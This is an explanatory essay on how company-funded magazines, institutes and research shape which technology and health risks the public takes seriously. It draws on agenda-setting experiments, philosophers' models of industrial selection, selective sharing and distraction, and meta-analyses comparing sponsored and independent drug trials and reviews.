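# How company-sponsored magazines, institutes and ethics programmes shape which technology risks the public takes seriously

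## What a company-sponsored venue is and how it could shape views of risk

A company-sponsored venue is a magazine, talk show, journal, institute, seminar or ethics programme that a company owns or pays for, and that discusses ideas instead of selling a product. Silica producers were paying for a scientific journal in the 1930s, Coca-Cola later set up an institute on nutrition, and AI companies now run magazines, shows and institutes. Such venues often discuss the dangers of their sponsors' own products. It is hard to tell whether the money changes which of those dangers the public takes seriously, because there are many steps between a company funding a venue and a reader worrying about a risk.

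### Kinds of venue

The broadest survey of corporate practice comes from public health. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on how companies try to influence science and found attempts in eight industries, including tobacco, pharmaceuticals, fossil fuels and gambling. In all eight, companies recruited outside people or groups to deliver their scientific messages and tried to get those messages into the press. Because the review collected only literature about corporate influence, it doesn't show how often sponsored venues turn out slanted. Several of its cases are sponsored venues, and the company's control over them varies widely.

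A company has the most control over a venue it owns. Coca-Cola created the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which issued position statements on nutrition to health professionals under the institute's name, so that they seemed to come from an unbiased scientific body. An owner can appoint the staff, set the topics and close the venue. It can also grant editorial independence, which lets the staff choose topics, guests and conclusions without the owner's approval, but it can usually withdraw that independence later.

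A company that makes a general gift helps pay the running costs of a venue that someone else manages, without commissioning any particular piece. Its influence comes mainly from the prospect of another gift, but some gifts also come with conditions. For example, the silica industry's money for the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene and Toxicology* also bought space for the industry's own abstracts, which made it close to a purchase.

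A company can also commission individual articles and place them in venues it does not control. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, describes how public relations specialists working for tobacco companies placed articles in medical journals under the names of academic scientists on contract, without revealing who had paid.

Finally, a venue may depend on a company for data and access, even if no money changes hands. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The two academic leads, who already had ties to Meta, could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by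 permission". In a newer collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four laboratories receive data on teenage users but may not ask which content those teenagers saw or shared. If some of the harm comes from particular content, such as posts about eating disorders, even honest researchers will not find it with that data.

A single institute can combine these arrangements, for example by using a general gift to cover its running costs while it writes commissioned reports with company data. All of them differ from advertising, which aims to sell something, and from lobbying, which seeks a decision from an official. People can usually see whose interest an advertisement or a lobbyist serves, and can discount the message accordingly. A sponsored venue puts some distance between the company and the message, which gives the company some credibility. The line between sponsored venues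 and lobbying is not always clear in practice, because a venue's material can reach officials. The International Centre for Alcohol Policies, funded by the drinks industry, produced *Drinking in Context*, which went to policymakers in low- and middle-income countries as a policy brief.

### From a payment to a public worry

The claim that a sponsored venue changed public views of a risk depends on four things: money affected who spoke, the choice of speakers affected what was said, what was said reached an audience, and the audience changed which risks it took seriously. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and the claim fails if any one of them is false. A slanted magazine without readers doesn't change anyone's views, and a popular one may have added very little if its writers would have published the same articles elsewhere.

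| Link | Evidence that can test it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money affects who speaks | Grant records, company documents, interviews with researchers and funders | Whether the same people would have found other backing |
| Who speaks affects what is said | Comparisons of sponsored and independent work, text analysis | Whether money caused the difference |
| What is said reaches an audience | Circulation and viewing figures, press coverage | Whether anyone took notice |
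| The audience changes which risks it takes seriously | Experiments, repeated surveys | Whether an effect in a laboratory lasts outside it |

Company documents are especially useful for studying the start of the chain because they can record why a company chose one speaker over another. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado recommends using them, along with interviews, to find out where bias enters. Company documents mostly become public through lawsuits, as the tobacco papers did, or through leaks, so historians have many from some industries and almost none from others.

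Funding also affects which findings exist to be discussed. Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that civil society groups consider broadly useful but that nobody funds or completes. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of people who live beside refineries and suspect that the fumes make them ill. Regulators typically sampled the air for twenty-four hours every sixth day and compared averages with the legal standard. Residents wanted to know how bad the air got during flaring or accidents, so they began taking their own short samples with cheap devices called "buckets". Officials objected, with some reason, that a reading of a few minutes cannot be compared with a standard for a long-term average. The residents' question about short peaks remained unanswered, so a magazine or seminar on air pollution would have had no findings on it to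 report, whoever paid for it.

The best-known evidence of a link between speakers and content is the funding effect, in which studies paid for by an interested party reach conclusions that suit it more often than other studies do. Social scientists coined the term in the 1980s after comparing drug studies with different funders. Krimsky gives the example of nicotine research, where scientists who acknowledged tobacco industry support typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved mental performance, while those who reported no such support were more evenly divided.

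A speaker can also serve a sponsor through framing, without reaching any false conclusion. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines this as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them stand out, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is morally at fault or what should be done. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them and commended American support for the other side. Frames also work by omission, since readers who never meet a rival explanation are unlikely to think of one themselves. Studies of company magazines need to allow for Entman's warning that a frame researchers detect in a text may have no influence on its readers, because they bring ideas of their own.

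Reach is the easiest link to count and to overrate. Legg and colleagues describe a campaign in which the American chemicals industry hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton to change the discussion of dioxin, a toxic by-product of industrial processes. The campaign trained scientists to speak to journalists and arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months. We cannot tell from the number of interviews how many people listened or what they thought of what they heard.

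### Whether audiences follow

Researchers study the last link as agenda-setting, which means influence over which issues people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Early studies compared how issues ranked in news coverage with how voters ranked their importance. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 studies since the first, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1968, and reports that most comparisons between the two rankings yield correlations of +0.50 or better. These correlations don't establish that the news influences voters, because editors may be following their readers.

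Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to take part on six consecutive days. On the first day, participants rated the importance of several national problems. On each of the next four, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's news, into which the researchers had spliced old but genuine stories about one chosen problem. On the last day, they rated the problems again. Fourteen people saw five extra stories about pollution, totalling fifteen minutes, and pollution rose from fifth to second place in their ratings. Its rank did not change among the other participants. Extra stories about inflation had no effect, probably because people already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20. The experiment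 shows that coverage can cause concern, but the groups were tiny, and the final questionnaire came only a day after the last broadcast, so it does not show how long the concern lasts.

McCombs reports in his overview that agenda-setting is strongest among people who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. For television, the correlation was +0.55 in that group, compared with +0.05 among people with little need for guidance. A new technology that people expect to affect them but do not yet understand seems to fit this description well. McCombs also describes a mayoral election in Taipei in which voters' images of the candidates closely matched those in two newspapers but showed no significant match with television news. He attributes the difference to voters knowing that the government and ruling party controlled all three television stations. If he is right, an audience that knows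 who is behind a venue may discount it, and a company magazine's influence would depend heavily on whether readers notice who owns it. However, he infers this explanation from a single city, and party control of television during an election reveals a vested interest much more obviously than a company's name at the foot of a page.

### Denied, ignored, or accepted and handed to someone else

"Downplaying a risk" can mean different things. The crudest form is denial, as when the head of the Lead Industry Association told a congressional subcommittee in the 1960s that "lead causes no public health hazard in America today". People are likely to dispute such a claim, and evidence can eventually disprove it.

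People can also ignore a risk that is real and undisputed. When independent research began to connect smoking with cancer, tobacco companies paid for studies of other possible causes, including hormones and "nervous tension". This tactic, known as industrial distraction, is hard to criticise because the studies themselves may be sound. However, the evidence that silence lowers concern is weaker than the evidence that coverage raises it. Iyengar and colleagues removed stories about pollution from some participants' newscasts, and after four days those participants ranked pollution where they had ranked it before. Years of silence might have a larger effect, or might keep a new risk from ever becoming a public concern, but a six-day experiment is too short to show this.

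The public may also accept that a risk is real but blame users for it, or expect only voluntary measures in response. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that ExxonMobil's public language emphasised climate "risk" and consumer "demand", which made customers appear responsible for emissions. They compare this with the way tobacco companies shifted responsibility onto smokers. According to Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*, ExxonMobil adopted this subtler language in the early 2000s, after outright obfuscating the science, so doubt about a risk can give way to blaming users as denial becomes untenable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in social media, where Facebook produced a study attributing more responsibility for polarisation to users than to its algorithm.

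Such arguments do not always come from companies. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli, Levi and colleagues (2020) catalogued arguments for doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening, and sorted them into four groups: redirecting responsibility, pushing solutions that change little, stressing the downsides of action, and surrender. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, cautioned that the same arguments can express citizens' legitimate concerns. Someone who asks who will pay for a climate policy may simply be worried about what it will cost them.

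Researchers who only ask people how serious a risk is will pick up denial, and perhaps neglect, but they can miss a shift of blame completely. A company magazine might make its readers more worried about a technology while persuading them that careful users and voluntary codes are the answer. To detect that shift, researchers also have to ask who caused the problem and who ought to fix it.

### The objection that companies fund their friends

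A company will tend to pay people whose views it already likes, so money and opinion may be correlated even if the money changed no one's mind. Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) warns against careless use of the funding effect for this reason. It describes the effect as a symptom with several possible causes and argues that social scientists should not assume by default that bias is the cause. If a drug company paid mainly for trials of drugs that already looked promising, for instance, it would get favourable results even from scrupulous scientists.

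The objection is often right as a defence of individual scholars, but it is much weaker as evidence that the debate is unaffected. Suppose five scholars think a technology's main danger is misuse by customers, five think it is the product's design, and each publishes two articles a year. A company then funds the first five and asks nothing of them, and the extra time and staff allow them to publish six articles each. Readers now see thirty articles on misuse and ten on design, so three-quarters of the articles favour a view that only half of the scholars hold, even though everyone involved is sincere. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. They argue that it compounds, because funded researchers publish more, are promoted faster and in time become the editors and reviewers who judge other people's work. A company can get a similar result through selective sharing, which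 means publicising only the true findings that suit it.

The imagined case assumes that the five would have published less without the company, and that assumption needs checking every time. If a university or a public funder would have paid for the same work, the company gained some goodwill from the sponsorship but did not change the debate. Measuring a sponsor's effect therefore means comparing the actual mix of speakers and topics with the mix that would have existed without the money, which researchers can rarely observe directly.

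Sponsors may influence researchers as well as select them. A review publicised by the University of Sydney (2018) included ten studies of researchers' own experiences, and found that industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. This suggests that some researchers change what they study, even if they never change a conclusion. The same studies found that researchers who accepted industry money tended to differ from those who did not in their views on how far industry should shape research. They may have formed those views after taking the money, or taken the money because they already held them.

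## Models of how funding shifts a debate without anyone lying

Philosophers of science simulate communities of honest researchers to find out how far a company could shift a field without any researcher changing a view to please it. The simulated scientists run experiments, share the results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The modellers then add a company with money or publicity and compare the outcome with a run without one. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, explain that simulation is useful here because researchers can't simply ask drug companies how they obtain favourable findings, clinical trials don't reveal how a bias got in, and single cases are too particular to generalise from.

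### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) develops the idea of industrial selection from a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, set off most heart attacks, and some thought that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this hypothesis, warned that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients needed no treatment. The Harvard researchers judged a drug by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more hopeful, judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia, which was much cheaper to measure and took days or weeks instead of years.

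Drug companies funded the quicker method. They also organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers who disagreed attended but gave no talks. Winkle lost his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests. Researchers who kept their favourable views published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Researchers without company money soon adopted the same measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

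Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with them, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. But selection may not explain the whole case, because other researchers could have seen Winkle's loss of contracts as a warning.

Their model removes that doubt because money cannot affect anyone's judgement in it. Twenty researchers test whether a drug works better than no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time, and no treatment succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher has a method that makes either option look somewhat better or worse than it is. In every round, researchers test the option they currently believe in, see one another's results and update their beliefs. Occasionally one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of a remaining researcher,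 with more productive researchers more likely to be copied. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, and the money pays for extra trials. Methods that favour the drug therefore produce more of the data, and more newcomers copy them.

In the model, even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the right answer. When all researchers used the same method, funding had no effect because the company had no methods to choose between. Diverse methods caused some error even without a company, so the company accounts only for the additional error.

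In a simple example, 100 research groups each publish one paper a year on whether a technology does harm. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and the other fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time, so 50 of the 100 papers report harm (40 from the first fifty groups and 10 from the second). If a company then doubles the output of the second fifty, they publish 100 papers, 20 of which report harm. The share of all papers reporting harm falls to 60 out of 150, or 40%.

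New groups gradually replace the old ones and adopt each method in proportion to the number of papers it produced. Two-thirds of the papers came from the less alarming method, so about 67 of the new groups adopt it and 33 adopt the other. If the company continues to double the output of the 67, only 32% of papers report harm. If it withdraws instead, the share is 40% rather than returning to 50%, because the new groups keep the methods they learned.

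This arithmetic is the same whichever method is right. If the less alarming one were more accurate, the company's money would have improved the literature. Holman and Bruner assume that the company's product is the worse option, as it was in the heart-drug case. According to *What, Me Worry?*, a review of writing on industry and academia, philosophers of science have mostly studied how company money distorts research, and the choice of what to model reflects that concern. The same review describes writers on science policy as ranging from neutral to enthusiastic about company funding.

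Public funding can make the bias worse. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, this happened when grants went to the most productive researchers, because the company had already made its favourites productive. Suppose a public funder pays for 100 more papers in the example above, before any new groups have formed. If all the money goes to the groups that publish most, the share of papers reporting harm falls from 40% to 32%. If the funder distributes it by lottery, the share rises to about 44%.

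Holman and Bruner propose that public funders should ignore industry-funded work when they judge an applicant's output. Doing so made the community in their simulation more accurate. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that funders could identify this work, because researchers' disclosures of company money are unreliable. They also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows from the start which result each researcher's method tends to produce, which no real company could know. In their own model, the company has to learn this from published results. It could still move the community to the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when methods were more diverse. Adding a second funder that chose researchers at random counteracted the company's influence.

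Real companies concentrate their support on a few researchers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that a tenth of the authors in its sample accounted for 79% of the industry funding and collaboration, measured in years. This does not show that companies picked those authors for their views.

### Selective sharing

A company can also leave the scientists alone and filter what other people hear about their work. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this with a network of scientists, a group of policymakers and a propagandist. The scientists are trying to find out which of two practices is better. They know the old one succeeds half the time, but they don't know that the new one succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time. For a hazardous product, the old practice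 could be continuing to use it and the new one giving it up.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in the new practice. In each round, those who favour it test it a number of times and share the results with their neighbours in the network. Those who favour the old practice keep using it and produce no evidence about the new one. Policymakers run no tests. They start sceptical of the new practice, listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs. The propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which the new practice did badly. If each study consists of ten tests, about 26% of studies of the new practice will show fewer than five successes by chance, and the propagandist can send these to the policymakers.

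Without the propagandist, policymakers reached accurate beliefs under a wide range of settings. With the propagandist, they often became almost certain of the wrong answer while the scientists agreed on the right one, even though every result they had seen was genuine. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war and approximate it with a formula:

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

Here B(t) is a policymaker's belief in the new practice in round t. Y_S is the average effect of listening to scientists, which is always greater than 1, and Y_P is the average effect of the propagandist, which is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, each further round takes the policymaker further from the truth. A long scientific dispute can therefore harm the public, although earlier models found that it often helps scientists by stopping them from agreeing too soon. If policymakers still listen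 to the same number of scientists, they gain nothing from the extra studies that more scientists produce, while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

A sponsor can greatly change a reader's beliefs by choosing which genuine studies to show. Suppose twenty studies have looked for a harm, and each had a 0.7 probability of finding it if the harm is real and 0.3 if it isn't. Fourteen found harm and six did not. A reader who starts at 50% should multiply the odds of harm by 7/3 for each study that found it and by 3/7 for each that did not. After all twenty, the odds are (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1, and the reader is more than 99% sure the harm is real. If a sponsor shows the reader only the six null results, the odds are (3/7)⁶, or about 1 to 161, and the reader's belief drops below 1%.

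Some independent reading helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose the reader also picks ten of the twenty studies at random and gets a typical mix of seven that found harm and three that did not. Three of the sponsor's six null results are then repeats. A reader who notices this ends up at 70%, while one who counts the repeats as new evidence ends up at 16%. Weatherall and colleagues found something similar. When they stopped policymakers from counting the same result twice, the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists. Repeats could easily go unnoticed if a company's magazine, talk show and institute all discussed the same study.

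The propagandist can also run its own studies and publish only the ones it likes, which works best when the studies are small. With enough money for 1,000 tests, it could run 1,000 studies of one test each and publish the 450 or so in which the new practice failed. A single study with 1,000 tests would almost certainly favour the new practice and leave the propagandist with nothing to publish. But Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less, attracts less suspicion and works well in large fields with difficult problems.

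Even an editor with no wish to help the company can slow the public's learning. In another version of the model, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, because the results that supported it were stronger on average, but much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. A sponsored magazine with a sincere policy of balance could delay recognition of a risk in the same way, at least among readers with no other source.

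### Industrial distraction

The propagandist in that model relies on studies that are misleading by chance. Sound research on another cause of the same harm can also lower concern about a product. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses the case of Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and weight as evidence accumulated that sugary drinks contribute to obesity. Inactivity also contributes to obesity, so Coca-Cola did not need anyone to produce bad science.

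The mechanism is called "explaining away". If you are sneezing, you might have a cold or the pollen count might be high. Learning that the pollen count is high makes a cold less likely, because the pollen already explains the sneezing. O'Connor and Freeborn apply this to someone who initially thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks lead to obesity and a 40% chance that inactivity does. When this person learns that obesity has increased, the figures rise to 77% and 52%. The person then learns from research that inactivity is a cause, and the figure for sugary drinks drops to 63%. The person has learned something true and reasoned correctly, but has lost most of the extra suspicion of sugary drinks that the rise in obesity had justified.

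This result depends on how the causes are related. O'Connor and Freeborn assume that sugary drinks and inactivity are the only possible causes of obesity, that each makes it more likely, and that they occur independently. The causes must also not amplify each other too strongly. If inactivity caused obesity mainly in people who drank a lot of soda, evidence that inactivity was to blame would make soda a more likely cause too, and Coca-Cola's research would have backfired.

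One objection is that accurate research ought to make people's beliefs more accurate. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the audience hears too much about one cause and too little about the other. This is plausible, but their calculation does not show it. The fall from 77% to 63% is the correct response to the new evidence, and it is a mistake only if the person is missing evidence about soda that would have raised the figure again. Distracting research can also be valuable. Freeborn told Northeastern Global News (2025) that the tobacco industry's funding of asbestos research had the "good effect" of improving knowledge about asbestos.

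Companies can also draw attention to the side effects of a policy they oppose. In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, wind power has an 80% chance of reducing the effects of global warming and a 50% chance of harming birds. If the two outcomes count equally, wind power has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Evidence that raises the chance of harm to birds to 90% lowers this to −0.1, which makes the policy look like a mistake. This reversal depends on giving the two outcomes equal weight, so a sponsor would need to influence how people weigh them as well as what people know. A third strategy, promoting a supposed remedy such as plastic recycling, usually requires false or misleading claims, since a remedy that worked would not need propaganda.

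A company magazine can draw attention away from some risks just by publishing more about others. Suppose independent writers have published twenty essays about the dangers of a technology, four on each of five risks. A company magazine then adds twenty essays, all on two of those risks. The share of essays about these two rises from 40% (8 of 20) to 70% (28 of 40). The share about each of the other three falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody has disputed or withdrawn any essay about them. Someone who reads ten essays at random will come across about three on those other risks, compared with six before. The reader will not necessarily worry less about them, since removing stories about pollution did not lower concern in the New Haven experiment.

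### When the effects shrink or disappear

Larger studies give the propagandist far fewer misleading results to share. With 100 tests per study instead of ten, the chance of a misleading result falls from 26% to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is less than 0.1%. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers whose scientists ran large enough studies learned the truth despite the propagandist. A big difference in how well the two practices worked had a similar effect.

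Large studies protect only against results that mislead by chance. They don't correct for industrial selection, because a biased method gives the same biased answer however often researchers repeat it. They also don't stop a company from publicising real benefits and keeping quiet about real harms. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman et al.) points out that Meta has published studies in which Facebook helped people after a loss and mobilised voters. These findings may all be correct and still give a one-sided picture. There are no large studies of a technology that does not exist yet, so people have to rely much more on arguments and expert opinion.

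Readers can also protect themselves by correcting for selection. In the twenty-study example, a reader who knows the total and knows that the sponsor shares every null result can work out that the other fourteen studies found harm, and will end up more than 99% confident of harm. Knowing only that the sponsor is selective is not enough, because six null results would be strong evidence of safety out of six studies, no evidence either way out of twelve, and strong evidence of harm out of twenty. Weatherall and colleagues add that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

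Having many independent funders weakens all three mechanisms if they don't share the company's preferences. If there had been 200 independent essays on the five risks instead of twenty, the company's twenty would have raised the share of its two favourites only from 40% to 45%. Funders with opposing interests may also offset each other. O'Connor and Freeborn note that in the mid-twentieth century the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. Such rivals could still crowd out research on possible causes of heart disease in which neither had an interest. Additional funders also help little if they all reward high output, as the public grants example showed.

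The models assume ideal reasoners, and real people may be easier or harder to influence. O'Connor and Freeborn point out that people tend to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly, even if they know it is false. This would make a well-funded campaign more effective than the models imply. But people who know who is paying may discount everything they hear, as McCombs suggested television viewers in Taipei did.

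A model can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it operates. Weatherall and colleagues claim slightly more for theirs, which they call a "how-potentially" model, meaning that it is realistic enough to explore processes that could really occur. They think that the model and the history of tobacco together give strong reasons to believe that such tactics delayed regulation. But the evidence that companies used the tactics and that policymakers responded has to come from the history. The size of an effect also depends heavily on the numbers the modeller chooses. In the example of the 100 research groups, the two methods found harm 80% and 20% of the time. If the figures had been 55% and 45%, doubling the output of the groups using the second method would have reduced the share of papers reporting harm from 50% to 48%, which few readers would notice.

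## Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies in science

Medical researchers have measured how sponsored and independent studies differ, not just simulated it. Most clinical trial reports state who paid for the trial, and trials in the same area are often similar enough for researchers to pool their results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons between sponsored and independent work since the mid-1990s.

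### Drug and device trials

In 2017, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, brought many of these comparisons together in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. The review covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions. The comparison of harms matters most for public views of risk, but it is also the least certain. The ratio was 1.37, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93, and only four papers supplied data.

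The reviewers also found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives which treatment. Defenders of company research can fairly point out that sponsored trials are at least as well run as others on these measures, but that doesn't explain why the results favour the sponsor. Better blinding should, if anything, make a product look less effective, because it stops people from seeing the improvement they hope for.

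Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks miss an industry bias. For example, conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Cochrane's *Welcome to the Author Digest, September 2025* (2025) announced a tool for assessing conflicts of interest in trials, which may soon let reviewers look for such bias more directly.

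Krimsky raised a better defence, that companies may test more promising products. The pooled ratios can't rule this out, because sponsored and independent studies often tested different drugs. Lundh and colleagues therefore claim more than their evidence supports when they write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results.

Favourable results are even more common among the trials that other researchers cite most. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 such trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with other funders as well. Good results may attract citations, so these figures don't measure how often sponsored trials succeed in general, but someone who reads only the best-known ones will usually find results that favour the sponsor.

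### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for the possibility that companies sponsor more promising products by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, introduced in 1993 as a competitor to Eli Lilly's Prozac, did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All seventeen trials were randomised and double-blind, and compared the two drugs on the same standard outcomes. Three trials with other funding are too few to support a conclusion, so Oostrom assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

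The method is easiest to follow for a single drug, the antidepressant paroxetine. When its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo. In trials without that involvement, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the drug's two leads over the placebo:

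(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

Subtracting the placebo figures matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more whatever they took. The effect favoured the sponsor in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that Oostrom could compare this way.

To combine the evidence, Oostrom used a regression of roughly this form:

efficacy = β × sponsored + constant for each drug in each pair + controls + error

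The constants control for whatever is fixed about a drug and its competitor, so β measures how much better a drug appears against the same competitor when its own manufacturer is involved. The estimate was 0.17 standard deviations. The average lead over the placebo, or over the weakest drug if there was no placebo, was 0.35, so sponsorship accounts for about half of the apparent advantage.

Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs, as their defenders suggest, and also choose weaker competitors. Neither practice can explain the effect of sponsorship that remains when trials test the same drug against the same competitor. Controlling for dosage, trial length, and the number and type of patients lowered the estimate only to 0.16, so these differences explained little of the effect. Sponsored and independent trials could still differ in unrecorded ways, such as how closely staff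 monitored patients.

The effect was larger, at 0.25, in comparisons limited to industry-funded trials, where rival companies had opposite interests. For antipsychotics alone, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight. This may be because small trials give misleading results by chance more often, as they do in the simulations of selective sharing, but Oostrom did not test this explanation.

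### Unpublished trials and pre-registration

Much of the effect seems to arise after a trial ends. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while results made much less difference to publication for drugs without a sponsor. This publication bias is a form of selective sharing.

The size of the publication bias is hard to establish because most unpublished trials are unavailable. Oostrom had data on 77 of them, and adding these to the analysis, counting each once, reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But the sample contained results for only about a quarter (23%) of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each known unpublished trial stands for four, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If the whole sample is only a quarter of all trials, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%.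 The conclusion that publication bias explains most of the effect depends on those last assumptions, and even then the estimates are imprecise.

Pre-registration is meant to make such gaps visible. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before they recruit patients, so other people know it exists even if no results appear. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after the change. It was also smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones, though with less statistical certainty. Registration may not explain the whole decrease, because other rules changed in the same period, including a 2007 US law that required researchers to report results. Only about a quarter of registered trials report results, and registers don't show what the others found.

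Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would have lowered the approval rate for the drugs in the sample from 77% to 70%. The estimate assumes that regulators accepted reported efficacy without adjustment, but they may already give less weight to a sponsor's trials.

### Reviews and commentaries

A magazine essay is more like a review article than a trial, since its author decides which studies to mention and how to interpret them. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. The figure is actually an odds ratio, so if one in ten independent reviews had reached that conclusion, about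 nine in ten of the affiliated ones would have.

Few of these reviews were systematic, so most authors had wide freedom to choose their evidence. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. The comparison can't show whether the industry changed its authors' minds or picked authors who already agreed with it, but in at least one case it did more than pick them. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces how a tobacco-funded review changed between its drafts and publication, after company executives had commented on the first draft.

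Tobacco is an extreme case. Cochrane's broader 2020 review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, looked at four kinds of document that recommend drugs or devices. The table shows its results beside those for trials. A ratio above 1 means that work with company ties was more often favourable, and the 95% interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

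| What researchers compared | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results of drug and device studies | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions of drug and device studies | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |

Opinion pieces, the closest of these to magazine essays, have the highest ratio, but it comes from only 284 pieces and the true value could easily be much lower. Pooling guidelines, committee reports, reviews and opinion pieces gives a more precise ratio of 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44. Most of the underlying studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as in which drugs they discussed. Authors without company money can also have interests. In one small study, guidelines with radiologists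 among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

Sponsored commentary can change which side of a debate appears to have more support in the literature. In 2019, Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, classified 826 journal articles about replacing cigarettes with supposedly safer products, such as e-cigarettes. About 61% were letters, commentaries, editorials and other pieces without new data. Of the articles with industry funding, 81% supported the idea, compared with 41% of those without. Overall, 406 articles supported it and 343 opposed it, but excluding those with industry funding left 270 in support and 319 opposed.

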